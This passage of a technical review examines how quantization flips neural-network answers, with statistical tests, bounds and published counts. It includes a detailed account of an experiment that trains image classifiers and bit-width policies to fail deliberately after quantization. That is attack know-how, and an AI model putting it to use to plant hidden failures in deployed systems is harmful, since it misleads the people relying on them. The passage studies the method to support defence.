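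The two Llama versions have similar numbers of right-to-wrong changes, 1,095 and 1,241, but the first passes easily and the second clearly fails. The second has 146 more right-to-wrong changes and 64 fewer wrong-to-right changes, so it has a net loss of 199 correct answers, compared with a net gain of 11 for the first.

The Idefics3 result on AMBER, a benchmark that includes questions about whether objects are present in a picture, is a significant improvement, but it includes 67 right-to-wrong changes. In the Polish study, the 3-bit model failed 7 of the 30 tasks that the 8-bit model had completed, but it also completed 8 that the 8-bit model had failed. The exact test therefore gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference.

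Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so evaluations should report flips. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without quantization. When they reran the unquantized Llama model, or changed its hardware or engine, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the outcomes flipped. They argue that there is no principled threshold for a flip rate. A harmless change should, however, split the flips evenly between the two directions, and a test can check that. By this standard, they conclude that the 8-bit Llama model in the table's first row "has no accuracy concerns at all".

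That conclusion is reasonable for average accuracy, but it leaves the number of transitory inputs unknown. The 8-bit version got 1,095 examples wrong that the original model got right, compared with 327 when the unquantized model ran on a different type of chip. Quantization therefore appears to have turned hundreds of correct answers wrong beyond the usual noise, even though total accuracy stayed the same. A team replacing a working model needs both the test result and the number of transitory inputs.

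Relying on a flip count alone is the opposite mistake, because the count doesn't show the direction of the changes. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical AI systems, notes this limitation.

### How many examples the test needs

Kübler and colleagues point out that the sample size needed to detect a given loss depends on the flip rate. Their formula for the test's sensitivity implies that a one-sided test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of detecting a loss when N is about

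10.8 × flip rate / gap²

Detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes about 54,000 examples if 2% of outcomes flip and about 271,000 if 10% do. Few benchmarks are that large, so a non-significant result often means only that the test was too small. The required number grows rapidly as the gap approaches zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two different language models whose correctness differed on 241 questions, with one model right on 121 of them and the other on 120. By its formula, detecting that gap would take about 2.4 million questions, which the paper treats as out of reach.

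Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out examples that are unlikely to flip, since examples that don't flip have no effect on the statistic. They ran the unquantized Llama model ten times on the MMLU-Pro benchmark with some randomness in its answers and removed the questions whose outcome never varied. This cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807 while keeping 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights.

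The shortcut saves time in detecting a gap, but it's less suitable for counting transitory inputs. It missed 356 flips, or 14%, all on questions where the model had seemed stable. It also raised the flip rate from 20.55% to 31.09%, because most of the questions it removed didn't flip.

### Losses confined to one part of the test set

A loss on one type of input may not show up in the total. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama-3.1 8B had 577 right-to-wrong changes and 549 wrong-to-right changes across six benchmarks, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.21). But on one of those benchmarks, GPQA, there were 17 right-to-wrong changes and 4 wrong-to-right. To check for isolated losses like this, Kübler and colleagues use a second test that finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of damage and corrects for having picked it out of six. This test gave a p-value of 0.014.

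The correction matters because a researcher who runs enough tests will find something significant by chance. Rehman and Shafique made 36 comparisons, and even if quantization had no effect, we would expect about two to fall below the 5% level. After the correction, ten remained significant, five of them losses and five improvements. The 4-bit Idefics3 scored 0.40 points higher than the original on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, but lost 1.24 points on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there.

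### What a count of zero allows

Finding no transitory inputs in a test set doesn't mean that there are none elsewhere. If a randomly chosen input has probability p of being transitory, the chance of finding none in N independent examples is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 10,000 examples, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a system that processes a million similar inputs a day could still make up to about 300 such errors daily.

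This limit is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on the upper side. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side, and its upper limit is about 3.7/N. Blagojevich and Sunderland use the two-sided interval, which gives an upper limit of 0.15% for their comparisons with no changes in 2,400 answers.

The limits become much looser for small subgroups. If the 10,000 images are divided equally into 100 classes, each class has only 100 images:

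| Examples tested, none transitory | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

A class with no transitory inputs among its 100 test images could still have a true rate of 3%, a hundred times the limit for the whole set.

Counts above zero are also uncertain in small samples. For 150 transitory inputs in 10,000 examples, a rate of 1.5%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 1.8%. For 3 in a subgroup of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from 0.5% to 4.3%. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for rare events and small samples, and *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses it for the rate at which language models change their answers when the options are reordered.

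All these limits assume that the test examples are independent and come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Ten thousand consecutive frames from a few videos contain much less information than 10,000 unrelated photographs, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. If the deployed model receives darker or blurrier images than those in the test set, the calculation places no limit on its rate of transitory inputs.

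## An experiment that built a worst case

Frank and Ardis, of Ohio State University and GE Aerospace, wanted to know how badly dynamic quantization can fail when a model's full-precision accuracy looks normal. Measuring ordinary models can't answer this, because nobody may have trained the worst possible model yet. So they trained networks to stay accurate at full precision but lose accuracy after quantization, and measured the drop.

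*Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (2023) had already studied a different kind of worst case. It measured the accuracy of existing methods on the worst-performing group of images and found most of them not reliable enough. Frank and Ardis describe their work as the first investigation of harm from dynamic quantization. That seems fair, although in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues had trained a ResNet18 whose accuracy fell from 93.2% to 10.0% under plain 8-bit rounding. The new element is the bit-width policy, which can spread a fixed number of bits over the layers differently for each image.

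### The starting networks

The experiment uses Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. According to Hugging Face's *The Oxford-IIIT Pet Dataset*, the set has 3,680 training images and 3,669 test images, or about 100 of each per breed.

Frank and Ardis trained a ResNet50, starting from ImageNet weights, on the pets for 20 passes through the data. They then trained three smaller networks from random weights for 1,000 passes to reproduce the ResNet50's outputs, a method called distillation. ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 88.03%, MobileNetV4-Conv-Medium (a design for phones) reached 88.01%, and RegNetX-1.6GF reached 85.53%.

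Distillation needs a measure of how far one network's probabilities are from another's. Frank and Ardis used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In this formula, p is the set of probabilities from the network being imitated (the teacher), q is the set from the network in training, and the sum runs over the classes. The result is zero when the two networks agree exactly. They divided all the scores by 5, the "temperature", before computing the probabilities. In the first section's example, scores of 2.0, 1.6 and −1.0 for cat, dog and horse gave 58%, 39% and 3%. At a temperature of 5 they give 40%, 37% and 22%. The flatter probabilities carry more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes, which matters when many of the breeds look alike.

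### Training copies in opposite directions

In the next stage, Frank and Ardis froze each small network and used it in turn as the teacher for copies of itself. They trained each copy together with its own bit-width policy. A robust copy should keep its accuracy after quantization, and a brittle copy should lose it.

For both, the training loss includes the divergence between the copy's full-precision output and the frozen teacher's. This term keeps the copy's full-precision answers close to those of the network it came from.

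The other part is a hinge loss on the quantized output, which pulls that output towards the teacher's answer in the robust copy and pushes it away in the brittle copy. A hinge loss drops to zero once its condition holds by a set margin, here 0.01, and the example then has no further effect on that part of the training. Without this cut-off, training could keep lowering the brittle copy's loss by making already wrong outputs more wrong.

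The copy and its policy train together with the same optimizer, so each can adapt to the other. Quantization also happens during this training, and the straight-through estimator replaces the missing gradients. The paper's title mentions post-training quantization, but the failure comes from a form of quantization-aware training with the aim reversed.

Weights stay at 16 bits throughout, and normalization layers and biases are not rounded, so nearly all the rounding error comes from the activations. The activation range is the distance between the smallest and largest values present.

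### Giving both policies the same number of bits

Frank and Ardis gave the robust copy and the brittle copy the same budget, a fixed total number of bits for all the layers' activations. Without this constraint, they could have made one copy robust and the other brittle by giving the first 16 bits per layer and the second 3, which would show only that fewer bits do more damage.

A penalty for missing the budget would not have been enough, because a policy could meet the budget on every training image and still miss it on a new one. They instead put a separate step after the policy. The policy gives each layer a preference for each permitted bit-width, and the step then picks one bit-width per layer so that the preferences add up to as much as possible within the budget. Mathematicians know this as the multiple-choice knapsack problem:

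maximise Σ preference(layer, option) × chosen(layer, option)

subject to Σ bits(option) × chosen(layer, option) ≤ budget

where "chosen" is 1 for exactly one option in each layer and 0 for the rest. For example, take three layers, a budget of 18 bits and these invented preferences:

| | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

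Every layer's preference is highest at 8 bits, but that would take 24 bits in total, which is over the budget. The best choice within the budget is 8, 4 and 6 bits, with a total preference of 1.3. Layer 2 gets 4 bits because it loses the least by dropping to that width.

The combinations for three layers are easy to check by hand, but ResNet18 has 20 layers of activations to quantize, and seven options for each give about 80 quadrillion combinations. Dynamic programming finds the best one by working through the layers in order and storing, for each number of bits used so far, only the best way to allocate them.

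The formula as written only sets an upper limit on the total number of bits. If a policy selected 4 bits for every layer in the example, it would use only 12 of the 18 available bits. Frank and Ardis state that a suitable choice of budget makes the total equal the limit, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If their program doesn't enforce it in some other way, part of the damage from a brittle policy could come simply from using fewer bits.

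### Results for 27 settings

Frank and Ardis tried three ranges of permitted bit-widths for each of the three architectures, with three budgets per range. This gave 27 settings, each with a robust and a brittle copy. With the widest range, the budgets are about 4, 5.5 and 7 bits per layer. The other ranges have somewhat larger budgets because their lowest permitted bit-width is higher.

The table gives the brittle copies' full-precision accuracy in percent, with the change after quantization in brackets.

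| Network | Permitted bits | Small budget | Middle budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3–10 | 86.35 (−39.36) | 87.76 (−26.11) | 86.56 (−42.19) |
| ResNet18 | 4–10 | 86.07 (−27.58) | 88.09 (−24.39) | 86.56 (−11.74) |
| ResNet18 | 5–10 | 86.65 (−23.64) | 85.58 (−64.78) | 19.00 (+0.51) |
| MobileNetV4 | 3–10 | 81.06 (−77.90) | 82.61 (−75.80) | 75.39 (−3.57) |
| MobileNetV4 | 4–10 | 77.13 (−57.29) | 80.89 (−56.28) | 84.27 (−0.05) |
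| MobileNetV4 | 5–10 | 84.30 (−63.72) | 82.56 (−55.09) | 85.65 (−0.49) |
| RegNetX | 3–10 | 76.48 (−23.74) | 75.39 (−34.26) | 80.92 (−0.95) |
| RegNetX | 4–10 | 75.96 (−28.29) | 78.77 (−33.66) | 84.87 (−11.99) |
| RegNetX | 5–10 | 76.32 (−50.97) | 85.64 (−25.02) | 86.07 (−19.70) |

The robust copies did much better. Of the 27, 22 lost less than 2 points or gained slightly, and the worst lost 4.89.

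Of the 27 brittle copies, 22 lost more than 10 points of accuracy when quantized. Only ten of those 22 had stayed within 2 points of their starting network at full precision. Seven of the ten are ResNet18s, three are RegNetXs and none is a MobileNetV4. One ResNet18 had an accuracy of 19.00% before any quantization, so the attempt to preserve full-precision accuracy failed in that run. The MobileNetV4 that lost 77.90 points was already about 7 points worse than its starting network, which a test before quantization would have shown.

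The clearest case is the ResNet18 pair with 4 to 10 bits and the middle budget of 130 bits, an average of 6.5 per layer. At full precision, the robust copy scored 88.17% and the brittle copy 88.09%, both slightly above the starting network's 88.03%. Quantization lowered the robust copy's accuracy by 0.22 points and the brittle copy's by 24.39. The number of images classified correctly fell from 3,235 to 3,227 for the robust copy and from 3,232 to 2,337 for the brittle copy.

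A difference of three images at full precision is far too small to tell the copies apart. The later loss of 895 correct answers can't be an accident of which images are in the test set, because McNemar's statistic for it is at least 450 no matter how many images changed from wrong to right, and the usual threshold for significance is 3.84.

### The transitory shares

Frank and Ardis report the share of transitory points for one pair of each architecture: 23.60% for ResNet18, 67.32% for MobileNetV4 and 27.09% for RegNetX. The reference network is the robust copy at full precision, so these figures use the strict definition.

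They mark the three pairs only by purple shading in their results table. In the text, they identify the ResNet18 pair as the one just described, but not the other two. If the percentages are shares of all test images, the bounds from the previous section still leave six possible MobileNetV4 pairs and seven possible RegNetX pairs. Frank and Ardis were looking for brittle copies that perform like the starting network, so the MobileNetV4 at 84.30% and the RegNetX at 85.64% are likely candidates, but this is a guess.

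For the ResNet18 pair, the number of transitory images under the strict definition can be bounded using three counts: a loss of 895 correct answers, the reference network's 434 errors and the quantized brittle copy's 1,332 errors. At least 895 − 434 = 461 images must be transitory, and at most 1,332 can be. These bounds are 12.6% and 36.3% of the test set, and the reported 23.60% lies near the middle.

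Frank and Ardis don't state the denominator of the 23.60%, but their published figures and the size of the test set give some evidence about it. The calculation below isn't theirs.

If the denominator is all 3,669 test images, 23.60% is 866 images. The other two shares also correspond to whole numbers of images, 2,470 and 994, after rounding. A random percentage with two decimal places would match a whole number of images about 37% of the time, so all three would match by chance about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence that the denominator is the whole test set. It can't be only the images that one of the ResNet18 copies gets right at full precision, because no whole number of images out of 3,232 or 3,235 rounds to 23.60%.

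The other natural denominator is the images that both copies get right at full precision. Let m be their share of the test set. The transitory images would then make up 0.236 × m of the test set. Any other right-to-wrong changes must come from images that only the brittle copy gets right, whose share is 0.8809 − m. Together these have to account for at least the accuracy loss:

0.236 × m + (0.8809 − m) ≥ 0.2439

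so m can't be more than about 83.4%. At that limit, quantization would have to lose every image that only the brittle copy had right. Smaller values of m relax this, but even at the lowest possible m, 76.3%, it would have to lose more than half of them.

This is possible only if the copies differ quite a lot at full precision. The robust copy would have to get wrong at least 5.3% of the images that the brittle copy gets right. The two ResNet152s that Yan and colleagues compared differed by about 6.6% on this measure, but they had separate random starts. The copies here share their starting weights and learned to imitate the same teacher, on an easier set of classes. The denominator is therefore more likely to be all test images, which gives 866 transitory inputs.

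On that reading, the simple count is larger than the strict one. The brittle copy's net loss was 895, so it has at least 895 right-to-wrong changes, and at least 29 of them are on images that the reference network gets wrong. The most it could have is 866 + 434 = 1,300, which would require 405 wrong-to-right changes.

### How training for failure can correct mistakes

A network trained to fail can still correct some of its mistakes because the hinge loss compares the quantized output with the teacher's answer, and the teacher is sometimes wrong. The starting ResNet18 gets about 12% of the test images wrong.

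Suppose a photograph shows a Staffordshire bull terrier, and the teacher gives 55% to American pit bull terrier and 40% to the correct breed. The brittle copy learned to match the teacher at full precision, so it makes the same mistake. Quantization then moves the copy's output away from "American pit bull terrier", as the training was designed to make it do. The nearest alternative is the correct breed, so the count of wrong-to-right changes goes up by one.

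This presumably happens less often on the training images, because a network trained for 1,000 passes has probably learned most of them, so moving away from the teacher's answer usually means moving away from the correct label. The teacher makes more mistakes on test images, so there are more to correct, particularly among similar breeds, where the second choice is often right.

The published shares suggest that such corrections occurred. If the shaded MobileNetV4 is the one at 84.30%, its transitory share is 67.32%, but its accuracy fell by only 63.72 points, so at least 3.6% of the test images must have changed from wrong to right. For the RegNetX at 85.64%, the corresponding minimum is about 2.1%. Both minimums hold only if this guess about the pair is correct and the shares are percentages of all test images.

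### Exchanging the policies

The brittle ResNet18 loses far more accuracy under its own policy than under other policies with the same budget. The full comparison covers the starting ResNet18 and its two copies, each under both trained policies and under random bit-widths.

| Network | Full precision | Robust copy's policy | Brittle copy's policy | Random bit-widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 88.03 | 87.92 | 87.68 | 87.79 |
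| Robust copy | 88.17 | 87.95 | 87.71 | 88.06 |
| Brittle copy | 88.09 | 87.08 | 63.70 | 82.50 |

The only large losses are in the last row. With random bit-widths, the starting network lost 0.24 points and the brittle copy lost 5.59, so the brittle copy is fragile even without a hostile policy.

Frank and Ardis suggest that the brittle policy has found weak points in its network and exploits them. Those weak points mostly appeared during the joint training, since the same policy lowered the starting network's accuracy by only 0.35 points. The experiment shows that someone can train a network and a policy to fail together. It is not evidence that an ordinary ResNet18 has hidden weaknesses that an unlucky choice of bit-widths would expose.

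Testing that possibility would require leaving an ordinary network unchanged and training only a policy to damage it. The exchange is a weak substitute because the brittle policy had adapted to a different network.

One of the 27 settings suggests that the policy isn't necessary for a large failure. When ResNet18 could use 5 to 10 bits, its small budget was 100 bits. With 20 layers, a budget of 100 allows exactly one assignment, 5 bits everywhere, so the policy had nothing to decide. The brittle copy still lost 23.64 points, while the robust copy gained 0.22. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues found at fixed bit-widths. (The same arithmetic exposes a problem with the MobileNetV4 budgets. The paper's figures imply about 77 layers, which need at least 385 bits when the minimum is 5, but the stated small budget is 340. One of the published numbers must be wrong.)

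### Where in the network the failure begins

Frank and Ardis then looked for the layers responsible. They quantized the activations in all layers before a given point, in all layers after it, or in a single layer, and kept the rest at full precision.

The damage started about three quarters of the way through ResNet18, in roughly the last tenth of RegNetX, and in the early layers of MobileNetV4. Quantizing only the layers where it started was enough to reduce accuracy significantly.

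Frank and Ardis think MobileNetV4's design for phones may explain the difference, but they leave the question open. Part of the explanation may be that many phone networks use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel of the image data separately and then mix the channels. Yun (2021) found in *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly* that activation errors build up more in these networks than in ordinary convolutional networks. An early error can then grow over many layers. Still, six of the nine robust MobileNetV4 copies lost less than 2 points, so the architecture doesn't make failure inevitable.

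For the ResNet18 pair, Frank and Ardis also compared the distribution of activation values before and after quantization. Quantization changed the brittle copy's distributions more often and more strongly than the other copy's. In the brittle copy's layers 15 and 17, which are close to where accuracy begins to fall, the share of values at or near zero rose by 15 to 20%.

Long-tailed activations, in which a few outliers stretch the range, can cause this effect, and it gets worse with fewer bits. If the range runs from 0 to 6, for example, values below about 0.01 become zero at 8 bits, and values below 0.2 become zero at 4 bits. If a network develops long tails in one layer and the policy gives that layer few bits, the network could lose most of the layer's information while staying within the budget.

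Zeros don't fully explain why quantization changes a model's answers. Layer 18 of the robust copy also gained many zeros, yet the copy's accuracy hardly changed, so later layers must not have depended on those values. Engineers can use a count of zeros to choose which layers to examine, but not to predict how many answers will change.

Frank and Ardis propose two remedies, both of which follow from the layer results. An engineer could leave the sensitive layers at full precision, or set the range by a quantile (a value that, say, 99% of activations fall below) and clip activations above it. The second remedy reduces rounding error but adds clipping error, and a network trained to fail under the original range might have been trained just as easily to fail under the quantile range.

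### A weak warning sign at full precision

It would be useful to recognise a brittle network before quantizing it. Frank and Ardis tested whether the two ResNet18 copies, at full precision, respond differently to damaged images. They applied nine kinds of change at increasing strengths: JPEG compression, blur, brightness, contrast, erased rectangles, noise, rotation, skewing, and altered input-normalization constants.

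The robust copy did better on many of them, but the differences were relatively small. Frank and Ardis find the result encouraging but say they would need more training runs to make the trend clear.

This warning sign may be less useful in practice. The comparison involves one robust and one brittle network, and any two networks trained for different purposes may differ a little on blurred photographs. An engineer would usually have no robust twin for comparison, so a slightly low score on blurred images would be hard to interpret. If the bit-width policy is already known, quantizing the network and measuring its accuracy takes less work than testing it on nine series of damaged images, and would have revealed the brittle ResNet18's problem at once. A full-precision warning sign would be most useful when the policy is still undecided, but that case is difficult because, as the exchange of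 policies shows, the same brittle network loses 1 point or 24 depending on the policy.

### How far the result reaches

Unlike the system in this experiment, most systems that engineers call dynamic adjust only their scales to the input, not their bit-widths. Dynamic quantization in PyTorch, a popular neural network library, doesn't support convolutions, which make up most of ResNet18.

Systems that choose bit-widths for each input are rare in practice. Shalby, Pittorino and colleagues explain in *DQT* that earlier systems had to convert numbers to floating point and back whenever a layer changed its precision, which used up much of the time they were meant to save. They say the approach has so far been "a largely theoretical exercise". Their own method avoids these conversions by dropping the lowest bits of a stored integer to reach a lower precision, so per-input bit-widths may become more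 common.

Shalby and colleagues' system resembles the brittle pairs in that a small controller trains jointly with the main network. Its aim is the opposite, to keep accuracy high and computation low, and a 4-bit ResNet50 built this way reached 77.00% on ImageNet. The system also clips activations at a learned limit instead of stretching the range to the largest value. Any harm from long tails would therefore come from clipping, and the pattern in layers 15 and 17 might not occur in the same form.

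All the results also come from one small set of pet photographs with closely related classes. Each setting has only one robust and one brittle copy, so the results table can't show how much a second training run would differ. Frank and Ardis also chose striking pairs to feature. The ResNet18 pair is enough to prove that a network with normal full-precision accuracy can lose 24 points after quantization. Estimating how often such a loss occurs would require testing networks that weren't trained to fail.

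Frank and Ardis count the transitory images but leave further study to future work, so it isn't known whether the images come from a few similar breeds or whether the three architectures fail on the same photographs. The images' full-precision margins would be especially useful to know. If the 866 images had unusually small margins, a tester could find many of them without quantizing anything. But if training for failure also overturned answers with large margins, the full-precision scores would be a poor way to predict which images this network gets wrong after quantization.

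## Counts on ordinary image classifiers

Frank and Ardis trained a network to fail after quantization and reached a transitory share of 23.60%. Ordinary image classifiers usually lose far fewer correct answers when the conversion to 8 bits goes well. A standard ResNet-50, for example, lost 1.45% in a 2026 test described below. A bad conversion can lose more correct answers than any network Frank and Ardis built, but it also ruins the network's accuracy, so a routine accuracy test reveals it.

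Most published counts are of disagreements, which include changes from one wrong answer to another. They therefore give only bounds on the number of transitory inputs, unless the task has only two classes or the researchers also report the direction of the changes.

### Conversion for phones

Hu, Xie and colleagues made an early broad count in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022). They trained eight networks on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras) and IMDb (film reviews, the only text). The networks are small by current standards and have between 7,206 and about 24 million parameters. The researchers converted them to 16 and 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, which Google uses for Android phones, and Core ML, Apple's equivalent. Hu,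 Guo and colleagues presented the same main results at the CAIN conference in 2023, in *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*.

The table gives some of the 8-bit results on ordinary test data. A positive accuracy change is a gain. The last column applies the bounds from the section on accuracy gaps, with the disagreements as the upper limit.

| Network and data | Converter | Test examples | Disagreements | Accuracy change (points) | Right-to-wrong changes |
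|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | TensorFlow Lite | 10,000 | 14 | −0.04 | 4 to 9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | TensorFlow Lite | 10,000 | 456 | +0.04 | 0 to 226 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Core ML | 10,000 | 181 | +0.36 | 0 to 72 |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam | TensorFlow Lite | 8,154 | 326 | 0 | 0 to 163 |
| DenseNet-121, iWildCam | TensorFlow Lite | 8,154 | 2,830 | −18.96 | 1,546 to 2,188 |
| LSTM, IMDb | Core ML | 5,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

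The IMDb count is exact because a review is either positive or negative, so every disagreement is a flip between right and wrong. With six disagreements and no change in accuracy, three answers must have changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The counts in all the other rows include changes from one wrong answer to another.

Converting ResNet-20 to 8 bits changed 456 answers with TensorFlow Lite and 181 with Core ML. DenseNet-121, which was not trained to fail after quantization, went from right to wrong on at least 19% of the test set when converted with TensorFlow Lite. Core ML's 8-bit version of DenseNet-121 lost 8.34 percentage points of accuracy. Hu and colleagues take these losses as a sign that both converters need more thorough testing.

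### A direct count on ImageNet networks

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted larger, publicly available networks with ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), using each converter's documented 8-bit method with 256 calibration images. Rane then counted the changes on 7,854 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, ten easy to tell apart and ten hard.

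In control runs, rerunning the original networks or changing the batch size or number of processor threads changed no answers. Neither did any of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic. Conversion to 16 bits changed at most 26 of the 7,854 answers. Almost all the 8-bit changes therefore come from quantization and not from the run-to-run noise that complicates counts on language models.

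The table shows the percentage of answers that changed in each 8-bit version, with the change in accuracy in brackets, in percentage points. Two of the converters could not produce a working 8-bit version of DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer.

| Converter | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | 4.07 (−0.15) | 9.73 (−0.80) | 26.48 (−13.81) | 72.93 (−59.69) |
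| TensorRT | 8.11 (−1.86) | none | 73.07 (−55.35) | 98.13 (−84.25) |
| ExecuTorch | 2.48 (−0.48) | none | 10.19 (−2.57) | 16.97 (−9.33) |
| LiteRT | 2.42 (−0.42) | 3.65 (−0.06) | 10.68 (−2.76) | 17.44 (−9.60) |

For ResNet-50 under ONNX Runtime, Rane reports that quantization introduced 114 errors and corrected 102, so the number of correct answers fell by only 12. The simple transitory share is 114 out of 7,854, or 1.45%. The 4.07% corresponds to 320 disagreements, only about a third of which were transitory inputs. Subtracting the 114 new errors and 102 corrections leaves 104 images that went from one wrong answer to another.

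Three other versions kept their accuracy within one point, by Rane's statistical test. Their transitory shares are at most 1.5% for ExecuTorch on ResNet-50, 1.4% for LiteRT on ResNet-50, and 1.9% for LiteRT on DeiT-tiny.

The two mobile networks did much worse. EfficientNet-B0 lost 84.25 points under TensorRT, compared with 77.90 for the worst of Frank and Ardis's 27 brittle copies. These results use default settings. Rane expects quantization to change fewer answers when the settings are tuned, for example by leaving some layers unrounded or using more calibration data.

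Rane then repeated the quantization with a different set of 256 calibration images. The two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 from ONNX Runtime disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the photographs, almost as often as either disagreed with the original. Requantizing a model with new calibration images will therefore probably produce a similar number of transitory inputs but a substantially different set of them.

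ExecuTorch and LiteRT changed the same ResNet-50 answers about 32 times as often as they would have if their changes were unrelated, and the ratio was at least 6.8 for every pair of converters. Some photographs are evidently likely to be affected by several quantization schemes.

Transformers of a more practical size have accuracy results but no counts of changed answers. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantized four small vision transformers on ImageNet. The most accurate, DeiT3, scored 82.70% at full precision, 82.59% at 8 bits, 81.38% at 6 bits and 65.29% at 4 bits. The drop at 4 bits means that at least 17.4% of the test images are transitory under the simple definition. At 8 bits, where accuracy drops by about 0.1 points, the transitory share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17.4%.

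The ranking of the four transformers also changed between full precision and 4 bits. DeiT3 fell from first to third, and the plainer DeiT rose from last to first, with 67.93% at 4 bits.

### Why accuracy changes so little

Quantization mostly changes answers that the network was unsure of, and many of those were already wrong. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain why quantized networks lose so little accuracy.

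Suppose a network gives its first choice a probability of 45% and its second choice 40% on each of 100 images, and these probabilities are accurate. If rounding swaps the two choices every time, 45 correct answers become wrong, 40 wrong answers become right and 15 answers stay wrong. The total number of correct answers falls by only five, but 45 of the images are transitory.

Xia and colleagues measured how quantization changed the answers of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They kept activations at 8 bits and lowered the weights from 8 bits to 4. At first, mainly low-confidence answers changed, and the rise in the error rate was only a small fraction of the share of answers that changed. With fewer bits, confident answers changed too, and the error rate rose much faster because most of those answers had been right. Counting disagreements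 is therefore most useful at about 8 bits, where answers can change with little effect on accuracy. At very low precision, the drop in accuracy already accounts for a large part of the count.

They also suggest that overconfident networks may keep their accuracy better. If a network gives 45% confidence to answers that are right only 35% of the time, changing those answers does less harm. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Their main comparison is between two networks on different datasets, and the same number of bits may cause very different rounding errors in each.

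### Images unlike the training data

An image that differs from the training data can be more vulnerable to quantization because the network may classify it by a smaller margin. The image may also produce activations outside the range chosen during calibration, and clipping them adds to the error.

Hu and colleagues tested their networks on digits and photographs with artificial damage such as fog, blur and noise, on animal photographs from other cameras, and on reviews from other sources. They count 42 shifted test sets, but that total seems to include the four ordinary test sets, and one of the MNIST sets contains unaltered images.

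Fog had the largest effect relative to undamaged images. The 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version of LeNet-1 changed 14 answers on 10,000 ordinary digits and 542 on 10,000 foggy ones. Quantization raised accuracy on the foggy digits by 0.78 points, so at most 232 of the 542 changes were from right to wrong.

Quantizing ResNet-20 to 8 bits with Core ML changed 181 of its answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. It changed more than that on 16 of the 19 sets of damaged photographs, with a maximum of 754 for an effect that imitates frosted glass. Quantization raised accuracy by 0.36 points on the ordinary photographs and lowered it by 2.67 points on photographs with Gaussian noise.

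Hu and colleagues report more disagreements on the shifted set than on the ordinary one in 241 of 294 comparisons. This slightly overstates how consistent the effect is, because they compare counts and the sets aren't always the same size. For example, DenseNet-121 had 14,279 disagreements on photographs from other cameras, but the ordinary test set has only 8,154 images, so the shifted set must be much larger.

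The 8-bit TensorFlow Lite results on CIFAR-10 don't fit the pattern. ResNet-20 changed more answers on ordinary photographs than on 18 of the 19 damaged sets. The other CIFAR-10 network, Network in Network (NiN), changed 514 answers on ordinary photographs, between 51 and 164 on 15 of the damaged sets, and between 604 and 883 on the other four: snow, spatter, speckle noise and zoom blur. These are the last four in alphabetical order. The effect of damage is unlikely to depend on the alphabet, so the NiN column may combine results from two different conversions of the network. Hu and colleagues don't comment on the jump. The Core ML results are better evidence about distribution shift.

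Quantization can also weaken methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Kuang and Wong treated a low top probability as a sign that an image came from outside ImageNet, and used a standard precision-recall score to measure how well this separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. From full precision to 4 bits, the score fell by an average of 15.0% and 19.2% for the two transformers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and by 9.5% and 12.0% for their counterparts without that extra training. Anyone deploying a system that rejects unfamiliar images this way would need to retest its threshold after quantization.

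### Predicting which answers will change

Hu and colleagues tested how well a small margin predicts a disagreement. They define the margin as the difference between the top two probabilities, not the top two scores.

They took all the disagreements for a network and an equal number of inputs whose answers stayed the same. For each of four measures of uncertainty, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The usual summary of such a test is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disagreement gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unchanged input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

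Margin had the highest AUC in 27 of 30 cases. On the image datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. (It was 1.00 on IMDb, but those classifiers had only a few test examples each.) The top probability alone was one of the weaker measures. Suppose a network gives its first choice 50% on two images. On the first image the second choice gets 49%, and on the second no other class gets more than 2%. The top probability is the same for both, but a tiny rounding error can change the answer only on the first.

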